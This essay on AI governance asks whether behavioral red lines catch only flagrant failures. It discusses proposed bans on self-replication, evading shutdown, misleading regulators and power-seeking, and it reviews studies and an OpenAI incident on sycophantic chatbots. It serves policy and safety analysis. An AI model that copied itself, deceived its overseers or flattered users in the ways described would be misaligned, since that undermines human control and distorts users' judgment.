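# Do Behavioral Red Lines for AI Catch Only Flagrant Failures?

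## What are behavioral red lines, and what is the objection to them?

Behavioral red lines are prohibitions on specific acts by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or helping someone build a biological weapon. The prohibition applies no matter who asked for the act, and even if nobody did. In most versions of the proposal, a company could not release a system until it had shown that the system will not cross any of the lines. Scientists and campaign groups have urged governments to adopt such lists since 2023. The main examples are short, with five to ten items each.

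Critics object that behavioral red lines catch only flagrant failures, meaning an AI system's single, identifiable acts that nearly everyone would call unacceptable. AI might also cause harm slowly, in small amounts to each of millions of people, or by changing how companies and governments behave, and a list of forbidden acts may miss all of these harms. Some critics also worry about false reassurance, where people believe a system or an industry is safe because it meets a test that covers only part of the risk.

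### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a leading advocate of behavioral red lines. His argument in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) starts from the rules for other risky products, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches. In all of these fields, the provider must show that a product meets specified safety criteria before selling it. Russell accepted that a provider may be unable to do this ("If that's not possible, so be it").

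AI has no agreed criteria of this kind. Russell conceded that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would exclude exactly the systems that pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin for civilization. Regulators also cannot prescribe a safe design, as they do for standard nuclear plants, because engineers do not have one for AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by imitating vast amounts of human text, and even their makers largely cannot explain how they work internally.

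As Gu (2025) reported in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, Russell told journalists in Hong Kong that general-purpose AI has too many ways of failing for anyone to "easily write down what it means to be safe". His solution is for a government to list some things it definitely does not want a system to do, and to require each developer to show, before release, that its system will not do them. The regulator then needs a list and a standard of proof, but not a theory of safety.

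Under Russell's proposal, a system that commits a forbidden act would come off the market immediately, and its provider might also pay a fine. Fortune (2023) reported that he put the fine at 10% of annual revenue. Providers would have to build in a working means of shutting down a system and all its copies, and use it if they detected, for instance, self-replication. He contrasted this with the voluntary commitment that major AI companies announced in July 2023, which listed several forms of unacceptable behavior but bound the companies only to "give significant attention" to them.

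The acts that Russell called unacceptable in the testimony included self-replication, breaking into other computers and giving guidance on biological and chemical weapons. He chose acts that are plainly intolerable, not necessarily the most dangerous ones, so the list also included defamation of real people. He also wanted the rules to make companies do much more research on making AI predictable and controllable, which they would need in order to comply. A narrow list might therefore improve systems in ways that it does not mention. Russell and eight other members of an expert council took up the same aim in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, where they wrote that compliance with a useful red line should take more than an output filter, a program that blocks forbidden text before it reaches the user. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an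 article on a blog of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the answer "probably they cannot" to the question of whether developers of current language models could prove compliance.

### Behavior and use

Many red lines for AI apply to human beings. A use red line prohibits people from using an AI system in certain ways, whereas a behavioral red line prohibits the system itself from acting in certain ways. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum give an example of each from surveillance. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets a use red line by restricting how people may use AI-based video surveillance. A behavioral red line would forbid an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, from spying on people through webcams, even if spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request.

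Authorities also enforce the two kinds of ban differently. They enforce a ban on a use mainly by punishing violations after the fact, as with most laws on human conduct. For a ban on a behavior, a regulator can require design features and tests before release, as with aircraft or reactors, and penalize any violations that still occur.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the governments it surveyed mostly prohibit particular uses of general-purpose AI, and that about half of those prohibitions are in binding law. The international debate on red lines instead centers on dangerous capabilities and on the developer's duty to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks them.

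### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together AI scientists from China and the West. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants called for red lines in AI development. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, according to the organizers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

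- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or to make itself more capable, unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
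- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and made developers responsible for showing compliance, which they could do through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Another joint statement, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, calls for immediately shutting down any system that crosses a red line and all its copies.

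The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a wider political campaign. Its organizers, who include the French Center for AI Safety and the nonprofit The Future Society, launched it in September 2025 during a session of the United Nations General Assembly. They ask governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, and say the campaign has more than 300 prominent signatories. They offer ten examples of red lines, six on uses and four on behaviors, without endorsing any particular one. They have also held workshops to find common ground. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes one of these, a closed session of 76 experts from 16 countries.

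Some of these lines forbid an ability as well as an act. One of the campaign's behavioral examples would ban the development of systems *capable of* replicating themselves without authorization. A system that could copy itself but never did would break that rule, but not a rule against the act alone. Lines worded this way resemble capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or a halt. Several AI companies have written such thresholds into their policies, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines treats these policies as a first step toward putting behavioral red lines into practice. Limits on ability and limits on conduct still require different evidence. A developer can test for an ability, but a guarantee about conduct has to hold for nearly everything a user might type, including prompts designed to get around the safeguards.

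### Gradual, diffuse and structural harm

*Gradual harm* builds up through many small steps. A student who has a chatbot draft one essay loses very little, but a student who does this for four years may graduate unable to write a clear page, and no one could identify a single essay that caused it.

*Diffuse harm* is spread across many people in small amounts, so it is hard to see in any one case. Suppose a shopping assistant steers customers toward products that cost a few cents more than equivalent ones. Nobody loses enough to complain or even notice, but over a hundred million purchases, customers lose millions of dollars in total.

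*Structural harm* comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions, without any single system misbehaving. For example, job applicants might begin to write their letters with AI. Employers would then receive many times more letters and buy software to sort them. An applicant who writes unaided, and so can send only a few letters, would soon have little chance of reaching a human reader, even though every program involved did what its user wanted.

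A single harm can belong to more than one of these categories. In his testimony, Russell imagined hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots every day. He wrote that the chatbots might gradually make the public more hostile toward China, and so make a nuclear war more likely "for no good reason". That harm would be both gradual and diffuse, but it could lead to an outcome as dramatic as any that a red line aims to prevent.

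### The objection

The objection to behavioral red lines has no canonical statement. Critics have pressed its parts separately and often with other targets in mind. Assembled from these strands, it runs as follows:

1. Behavioral red lines cover only discrete, dramatic acts.
2. Much of the harm to expect from AI takes other forms: gradual, diffuse or structural.
3. People will mistake compliance with the list for safety, or the list will displace other rules.
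4. Therefore behavioral red lines are inadequate, or even counterproductive.

The last step contains two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker one is that red lines are incomplete, because a world that enforced them perfectly would still face serious harm from AI. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to establish this. The stronger one is that red lines are counterproductive, so the world would be better off without them. That requires premise 3, and the damage from misplaced trust and missing rules would also have to outweigh the damage that the lines prevent. If a list of red lines made some regulators complacent but stopped one engineered pandemic, it would very probably be worth having.

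People can therefore accept the weak conclusion and still want red lines without contradicting themselves. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the Global Call, suspected that Russell's candidates "will only cover a small part of total AI risk" but said this was no reason not to adopt them. This is only an online comment, so it carries little authority.

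Lee (2026) gives a version of premise 1 in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, objecting that current approaches draw red lines case by case, around specific prompts, outputs and harms. Lee would instead draw them around the priorities among values, evidence and sources that govern how a system reasons. This objection is to how people write red lines, and it leaves room for better ones.

Premise 1 is too strong as a description of the existing lists. The Beijing line on deception concerns a consistent pattern of misleading people, which may contain no dramatic moment. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum included discrimination among their nine examples, and discrimination is often diffuse. For example, a slight bias in a hiring program may be invisible to each applicant it rejects. Among red lines on how AI is used, the Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes continuous monitoring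 of AI products for children on the ground that the harms "are cumulative and may not be immediately visible". But premise 1 does hold for mass unemployment, which the same campaign warns of in its opening text but does not address in any of its ten examples. A red line against it would be hard to write because unemployment is not an act that a system commits. The lists also favor clear-cut acts because their drafters want rules that a regulator can test and that nearly every country can accept.

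*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) supports premise 2 by contrasting two hypotheses about how AI might cause a catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis, which Kasirzadeh regards as the conventional one, is that an abrupt large-scale event destroys humanity or permanently cripples it, as when a superintelligent system pursues a goal at everyone's expense. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, interact over time and weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust, until a modest shock can start a chain of failures that ends in irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh is challenging the usual picture of existential risk, but her argument also applies to red lines, because prohibiting the decisive event would not prevent this gradual weakening. However, red lines do forbid some of the disruptions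 she describes, such as cyberattacks. Her accumulative hypothesis is also only about causes, and premise 2 needs a reason to think that this kind of harm makes up a large share of the total.

Russell's own Senate testimony partly supports premise 2. He said that recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media, appear to manipulate users by changing their behavior over a long period. He also expected AI to eliminate many jobs rapidly and perhaps to weaken society by removing the incentive to learn. He called these last two topics crucially important but set them aside as not directly related to the hearing's focus on regulation.

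Behavioral red lines address some of AI researchers' concerns but not others. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them placed automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and the Beijing statement has a line against systems that improve themselves without human approval. But the most common concerns were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, and a company could cause either without its systems committing a forbidden act. The sample is small (the interviewers invited 182 people) and came partly through personal networks, so the counts are not a survey of the field.

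Premise 3 is a claim about how people and institutions respond to a list. An essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center contains a related warning that, without credible enforcement, governance frameworks risk becoming "symbolic rather than protective". However, the essayist supports red lines and wants firm bans on uses such as social scoring and mass biometric surveillance, because some harms are systemic and hard to reverse. The essayist's worry is weak enforcement, whereas Premise 3 has to hold even for a list that governments enforce well, since people would have more reason to trust such a list and perhaps less reason to ask for anything else.

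The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues were split over whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, while almost all of them favored measures to increase transparency. Some gave reasons why particular safeguards might be worse than the problems they were meant to solve. But a researcher can doubt that a red line would work without thinking it would do harm, so the split is at most indirect evidence for the strong conclusion.

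Defenders of red lines accept the weak conclusion but reject the strong one, because they see the lines as a minimum requirement that leaves room for stricter or wider rules. Russell had already described his proposed requirements in 2023 as "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety".

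## Why do lists of red lines favor dramatic, clear-cut acts?

The objection's first premise is that behavioral red lines cover only discrete, dramatic acts. This can happen without drafters intending it, because gradual, diffuse or structural harms do not easily meet all the criteria they have published for a good red line. Diplomacy narrows international lists further, since they can contain only what rival states will accept.

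### Three criteria

In March 2025, Russell and his eight co-authors at the World Economic Forum named three properties that a red line should ideally have:

- *Clarity*: the forbidden behavior is well defined and measurable.
- *Obvious unacceptability*: a violation does severe harm and clearly breaks social norms.
- *Universality*: the line applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times.

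Each property makes a line easier to enforce. Developers cannot show that a system will never do something if nobody can tell when it has done it. If a regulator takes a product off the market after one violation, as Russell proposed, the violation must be serious enough to justify the penalty. And a company that sells the same system in a hundred countries would struggle to comply with a line that differed from one country to the next.

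A clear rule can cover gradual harm. Suppose a regulator wanted to stop chatbots from flattering their users. It could write 1,000 test conversations in which the user states a false opinion, and ban any chatbot that agrees more than 5% of the time. That rule is measurable, but few people would be outraged by a chatbot that scored 6%, and the regulator could have justified 4% or 8% equally well. In contrast, explaining how to make a virus more contagious is intolerable even once. It is easiest to draw a line that is both clear and obviously justified around acts like this, which are flagrant failures. Requiring red lines to be universal also excludes acts whose wrongness depends on local law or custom.

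The table below applies the criteria to eight candidates. Russell and his co-authors raise the doubts about defining weapons advice, defamation and discrimination, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* draws the contrast in clarity between self-replication and power-seeking. The other entries apply the criteria directly, and some are open to dispute.

| Candidate | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality |
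|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Good: it involves identifiable actions and outcomes | High, because copies could escape human control | High |
| Breaking into computers | Good, if it is clear who gave permission | High | High, although states hack one another |
| Advice on weapons of mass destruction | Weak: it depends on what the user knows and intends | Very high | High |
| Defamation | Partial: the law has gray areas | Moderate: some victims suffer badly | Low: legal definitions differ |
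| Discrimination | Partial: testers can measure it once they agree on a definition | High in blatant cases, lower for a slight bias | Low: protected groups differ |
| Power-seeking | Weak: it resembles ordinary use of resources | High in extreme cases | High in principle |
| Flattery of users | Partial: testers can count it, but the limit is arbitrary | Low: each instance seems harmless | Low: norms of politeness differ |
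| Job displacement | Weak: there is no single act to forbid | Low: many people welcome automation | Low: countries gain and lose differently |

Only self-replication and breaking into computers meet all three criteria with few reservations. Even self-replication fits "severe harm" awkwardly, because a new copy of a program hurts nobody by existing. Russell and his co-authors object to what could follow, such as copies that evade a shutdown, so the red line forbids a clear act as a proxy for a danger that is less clear.

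A red line against weapons advice is hard to define clearly. A paragraph on growing bacteria might be useless to a teenager but supply the missing step to a trained microbiologist, so a tester cannot judge the text alone. Yet the Beijing statement and the examples from the World Economic Forum and the Global Call for AI Red Lines all include a line against helping with such weapons. Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call's examples include defamation or discrimination, which Russell and his co-authors also found hard to define. Drafters seem to accept vague lines when the possible harm is catastrophic, which pushes the lists further toward dramatic acts than the criteria alone would. The comparison is only suggestive, since the three lists had different drafters and the Beijing group was concerned with extreme risks from the start.

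### Narrowing the gray area

The article on the OECD's blog describes a method for making a vague line precise enough to test. Policymakers, regulators and experts first define which behavior is definitely acceptable and which is definitely unacceptable. They then work through specific cases in the gray area between the two until very little ambiguity remains. The burden of proof passes to developers only after this work is done.

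Self-replication suits this method. A company that starts a thousand copies of its model to serve more customers is plainly acting acceptably, while an agent that copies itself onto a stranger's server without permission is not. A harder case is a coding agent that launches ten helpers on the same model to divide up a job. The regulator might allow helpers that run on the user's own account and stop when the job is done. A few dozen such rulings could settle most cases that come up in practice.

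Power-seeking is harder to define. Two unclear cases in the article are a persuasive answer to a question, which might count as an undue gain in power, and gathering extra computing power for a harmless goal that the user chose. The article's suggested definition is any action that leaves a system substantially more able to achieve goals in the future. That might also cover installing a useful program or saving notes for the next task, and the word "substantially" leaves much of the ambiguity unresolved.

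The article's alternative is to list special cases. A regulator could, for example, forbid a system from opening bank accounts, collecting passwords or renting computers without its user's authorization. These rules would be precise enough to test, but they would reduce a broad worry about power to a short list of discrete acts. A system that gained influence because thousands of officials came to rely on its advice would break none of these rules.

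The two boundaries are easy enough to find for flattery. A chatbot may compliment a good cake, but it should not tell an inventor that his perpetual-motion machine will work. But if flattery does harm over several years, much of that harm may come from replies that any reasonable regulator would consider acceptable, and settling the doubtful cases would not restrict those replies.

### A precise line can miss its target

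Making a red line more precise can also reduce what it covers when the feared event is dramatic. Field and colleagues interviewed people about automated AI research in August and September 2025. They used "red line" broadly, to mean a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if a system crosses it. Interviewees on both sides of the debate over red lines described a specification problem, in which a more exact threshold corresponds less closely to the risk. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said that a more concrete line becomes "more decoupled" from the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

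Suppose a government drew the line at a score of 80% on a standard test of research skills. A model might score 85% and still need people to choose every experiment, which would make it a false alarm. The government would also miss a model that scored 70% but was very good at the few tasks that matter most for building its successor. It could return to the phrase "autonomous self-improvement", which describes the actual worry, but the interviewees thought this hard to measure. Ordinary software optimization might count as self-improvement. The Beijing statement puts self-replication and self-improvement in the same red line, though self-replication is much easier to define.

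Some interviewees also doubted that anyone could choose the right time to set a threshold. One researcher at a leading AI company expected that any limit set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because systems might pass it without much happening. A former researcher at such a company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Crude rules miss a lot, but drafters accept this partly because outsiders can see whether a company has followed them.

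This evidence concerns the difficulty of drawing lines, not gradual harm itself. The interviews covered one dramatic risk, and Field and colleagues do not report how many people raised the specification problem. Only one researcher developed the themes from the transcripts, so nobody checked whether a second reader would find the same ones. But the argument does not depend on how many people raised it. A government that wants a testable line has to substitute something measurable for the thing it fears, and the substitute can flag harmless cases and miss dangerous ones.

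### Which risks suit a threshold?

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) compares dramatic and diffuse risks more directly. It reports a survey of 76 experts who worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The experts considered 27 safety measures and rated on a five-point scale whether each would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN harm, and bias and discrimination.

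One of the measures was "intolerable risk thresholds", meaning red lines for risk or capability set by a third party such as a standards body or regulator. Companies would have to monitor their models against these lines and be ready to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed one. Depending on the risk, between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would work.

In written comments, experts said thresholds would be especially helpful for CBRN and infrastructure risks. Several found them difficult to define for more abstract risks such as bias or effects on democracy. Experts made similar comments about other measures in the survey. They thought filters on a model's inputs and outputs work best where harmful content is easy to define, as with weapons. They thought bans on high-stakes applications would be less effective against bias and damage to democracy because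 these are more diffuse, and that safety drills suit fast emergencies better than slow problems. One expert thought incident reports might work better for discrete harms than for cumulative effects.

These comments support premise 1 as a claim about where thresholds work best. They do not show that thresholds are useless elsewhere, since at least 51% of the experts expected them to reduce each of the four risks. Bias is easier to handle than the comments on thresholds imply. One expert listed it with CBRN as a specific, well-defined risk that outside auditors could examine. An auditor could send a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and measure the gap in results, but somebody would still have to decide how large a gap is intolerable. No comparable test exists for whether a chatbot is damaging a democracy.

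The survey has several weaknesses. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, but only a quarter answered, and few of them worked in industry. The researchers told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required and overseen by a competent regulator, which probably made every measure look better than it would be in practice. They also condensed about 120 pages of comments, partly with a language model, and mostly attributed opinions to "several" or "multiple" experts without giving counts. The results show what specialists expected in 2024, before anyone had data on how well the measures worked.

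### What rival governments can agree on

International politics also narrows the lists. The organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They see this as a reason for optimism, because even hostile governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. One of their example lines would keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, a principle that the United States and China have already accepted.

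The same reasoning discourages red lines on many slower harms. No government gains from an engineered pandemic, but a country that exports AI could profit from automation that puts people out of work elsewhere. Its own ministers might see the lost jobs as a necessary part of growth. Some governments also want surveillance tools that others consider an abuse of human rights. A drafter who needs nearly every government to sign has good reason to leave these subjects out.

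According to the organizers, the same six domains emerged independently in each of their workshops:

- help with CBRN weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They held six workshops in five countries within six months. This is evidence of agreement among people who attend meetings on red lines, many of whom probably knew the earlier lists. It is weaker evidence about governments as a whole.

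Looking for agreement almost automatically shortens a list, because any group can remove an item by failing to mention it. One of the workshops, the Athens Roundtable, identified seven domains, including human rights and justice, which is missing from the campaign's six. The campaign's opening text warns of "systematic human rights violations", but neither these nor mass unemployment has its own domain. Human rights are still partly covered, because the campaign's examples include a red line against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. That example cites a recommendation that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021.

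Mass manipulation and children's safety also do not fit well with the claim that political agreement leaves only dramatic acts. Manipulation may consist of many small nudges, and the campaign's example, on superhuman persuasion, concerns influence over large populations. However, the campaign lists its example lines on both subjects under uses of AI, while its four behavioral examples concern cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that people cannot shut down.

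### What countries have prohibited

National rules look different. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper from August 2026, covers laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills in 19 countries and territories and the European Union. None of these hosts a developer of the most advanced AI models. The paper reports 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, of which 90 target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome.

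Only 43% of the prohibitions fell within the Global Call's six domains. Only one concerned CBRN weapons, and none concerned offensive cyber capabilities. In the European Union, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, all but one dealt with manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Eight of the practices the EU AI Act bans, including scraping facial images, fall outside all six domains.

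The researchers attribute this pattern to the legal tools each country already had. Legislators could add a ban on, say, sexual images of children to existing criminal law and online safety rules, but they had no similar starting point for a model that resists being switched off. National legislators also do not need rival states to agree, so they can prohibit what their own voters find objectionable.

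This evidence goes against a broad version of premise 1, that prohibitions in general favor spectacular disasters. It is weaker evidence about behavioral red lines, because laws mostly regulate people and companies. The researchers dropped the simple division between behaviors and uses because almost every prohibition would have fallen into the same category. They also excluded the United States, China, and rules on defense and national security. The count therefore omits rules on military AI, one of the campaign's six domains, and the 43% might be higher if they were included. Many of the 127 prohibitions, including four-fifths of those on capabilities, are not law.

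The mapping also casts doubt on how clear the dramatic lines are in practice. Four sets of rules address loss of control, but no two share a threshold or a trigger. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people. An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and for switches that stop a system in real time. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies when developers should not proceed. Even if negotiators agreed that loss of control belongs on a list, they could still have most of the drafting left to do.

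Of the 39 absolute bans in the sample, 27 specify no way to detect a violation, a much higher share than among conditional bans. Legislators can therefore pass a ban that sounds like a red line but does not meet the criterion of measurability.

### Exceptions among the behavioral lines

The strongest counterexamples to premise 1 come from Russell's own group. Its nine examples at the World Economic Forum begin with self-replication, breaking into computers, advising on weapons of mass destruction and physically attacking people. The other five are impersonating a human, defaming real people, conducting unauthorized surveillance, disclosing private information and discriminating. These five are not dramatic acts, and most violations would never make the news. The group did not recommend that regulators adopt all nine, and its doubts about defamation and discrimination show how much harder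 these are to define clearly.

Impersonation is the clearest exception because it meets the criteria fairly well. A tester can ask a chatbot whether it is human and easily recognize a false answer. One such lie may do little harm, but if chatbots told it in millions of conversations, people could lose confidence that anyone they met online was real. A red line could prevent much of this diffuse harm by forbidding each lie. A ban on disclosing private information works similarly, since testers can often identify a leak even when the victim never learns of it.

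Premise 1 therefore holds as a tendency, and it is more accurate about acts than about harms. A behavioral red line can address a diffuse or gradual harm if each act that contributes to it is recognizably wrong. It helps much less when each act is acceptable on its own, as when a student asks a chatbot to draft one more essay. How much premise 1 matters then depends on how much serious harm can come from behavior that no sensible list would forbid.

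## How can permitted behavior add up to serious harm?

A harm too small to forbid can become serious if a system repeats it often enough. This idea lies behind the objection's second premise, that much of the harm to expect from AI is gradual, diffuse or structural. Gradual and diffuse harms could add up to a lot of damage even if a system respected every red line. It is harder to show that real systems cause such damage. Studies have found mostly small effects, several null results and, in one large experiment, a benefit.

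### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose a rule forbids only acts whose harm exceeds a threshold, T. A system that performs N acts without breaking the rule can still cause total harm of up to N × T, so the upper limit on total harm grows in proportion to the number of acts.

For example, a regulator might forbid a shopping assistant from recommending any product that costs over $5 more than an equivalent one. If the assistant fully complies, customers could still lose up to $5 per purchase, which adds up to at most $5,000 over 1,000 purchases but as much as $5 billion over a billion.

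The arithmetic shows how much harm a threshold leaves possible. The actual loss depends on the average harm, which may be far below the threshold. If the assistant usually finds a better price than customers would have found alone, they save money overall, because small benefits add up just as small harms do.

The regulator could lower the threshold, T, but to keep the total loss from N purchases below H, it would have to set T no higher than H/N. Keeping losses on a billion purchases under $1 million would require a threshold of a tenth of a cent, and the threshold would have to halve whenever the number of purchases doubled. Testers could hardly measure such a small loss from a single recommendation, and almost every imperfect recommendation would break the rule.

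The calculation also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. But some harms fade with repetition, as when a user learns to ignore a chatbot's compliments. Others compound. A person who accepts one false belief may find the next one easier to accept, so a hundred replies could do more damage together than they would separately.

Drafters of behavioral red lines who list only acts that are intolerable even once are in effect setting a high threshold for harm, though not one measured in dollars. A popular chatbot also performs a very large number of acts. If a billion users each had 100 conversations a year with it, that would be 100 billion conversations a year.

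### Harms that nobody notices

The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme version of this problem, the "harmless torturers", in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim strapped to a machine, and each turns his machine's switch a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end each victim is in agony.

The torturers then change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse, and each could claim that he has harmed no one. A rule against noticeably hurting someone would permit every press of the button. Parfit thought that each torturer still acts wrongly, because his act belongs to a set of acts that together cause terrible suffering.

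Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, replied in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that such cases are impossible. Suppose someone asks a victim after every turn of the switch whether he feels worse than he did at the start. He says no after the first turn and yes after the last, so some later turn must change his answer, and that turn makes a difference he can notice. Since the torturers do not know which turn that will be, each takes a small chance of causing noticeable harm, which is a reason not to turn the switch.

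Parfit and Kagan both condemn the torturers, so a regulator can decide that small contributions matter without settling their dispute. But Kagan's reply draws attention to the different ways the same small average harm can arise. A chatbot might make every user very slightly worse off, or it might seriously hurt one in a thousand and leave the rest unharmed.

The analogy is imperfect because Parfit's torturers are separate people. A company that runs a chatbot is more like one person pressing all thousand buttons, so it cannot excuse itself by saying its contribution is negligible. The excuse is more plausible when many companies each add a little to the same problem.

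### A hypothetical example of detection

Researchers may struggle to detect a small effect even when it seriously hurts some people. A hypothetical example is a chatbot that raises the share of its users who develop severe insomnia in a given year from 1.0% to 1.1%.

A common rule of thumb for the size of a trial is n = 16p(1 − p)/d², where n is the number of people needed in each group, p is the usual rate of the problem and d is the difference that researchers want to detect. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the conventional level of statistical significance. With p = 0.01 and d = 0.001, n is 158,400.

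Now suppose that 1.2 billion people use the chatbot every week. This is realistic, since CTV News reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced more than one billion active users. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would then mean 1.2 million more people with the problem.

A trial with 340 people in each group would very probably miss the rise. By the same rule, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be from 1% to just over 3%. A null result from a trial that size would be compatible with more than a million injuries.

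The victims could not easily prove their cases either. Out of every 1,000 users, 11 would develop the problem, and 10 of those would have developed it without the chatbot. Each of the 11 would have only about a 9% chance of being the one whose problem the chatbot caused, far short of the more than 50% usually required in a civil lawsuit.

The company itself is in a better position, because the two groups would need about 320,000 people in total, less than 0.03% of its users. But it would have to follow them for a year and ask about their sleep, and companies more often record whether users liked a reply and came back.

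### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. According to the company's explanation of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

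OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it. None of the tests before deployment tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.

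OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, recognized by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and started restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The episode is good evidence that a company can test for flagrant misuse and still release a model with a flawed personality to a huge audience. OpenAI did not say how many people the update had hurt, so the amount of harm is hard to judge from this case. The flaw was also fairly obvious. A model half as flattering might have gone unnoticed for months and had a larger total effect. OpenAI later promised to treat problems of personality and behavior as possible reasons to block a launch, so a developer can set limits on flattery.

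### Does flattery distort judgment?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how sycophantic AI models are and how this affects users. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer at fault in every post, but on average the models answered that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

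In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. In another experiment, 804 people read invented disputes with an AI reply, and the effects were larger. Participants in both experiments trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The version the researchers published in *Science* (2026) has three experiments with 2,405 participants.

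Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the differences between the chatbots caused the differences in attitude. But Cheng and colleagues measured the intentions people stated right after the conversation, not whether anybody apologized. They also compared one chatbot with another, so the results do not show whether people who consult a sycophantic chatbot have worse judgment about their conflicts than people who consult nobody.

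Two members of that team later joined other researchers to look for effects that build up over time. In the three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day.

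The sycophantic group preferred friends and family over the chatbot for personal advice by a smaller margin than the neutral group did, with a difference of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group. Hardly anyone would notice a 0.19-point change in their own life, but it could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of people.

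The trial did not find that the sycophantic group spent less time with other people, felt less understood by them or showed less intellectual humility. The shift in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and persisted, and most measures that participants reported after each session stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. Only the feeling that the chatbot understood them grew. These results are weak evidence of gradual harm, although three weeks is short compared with years of use.

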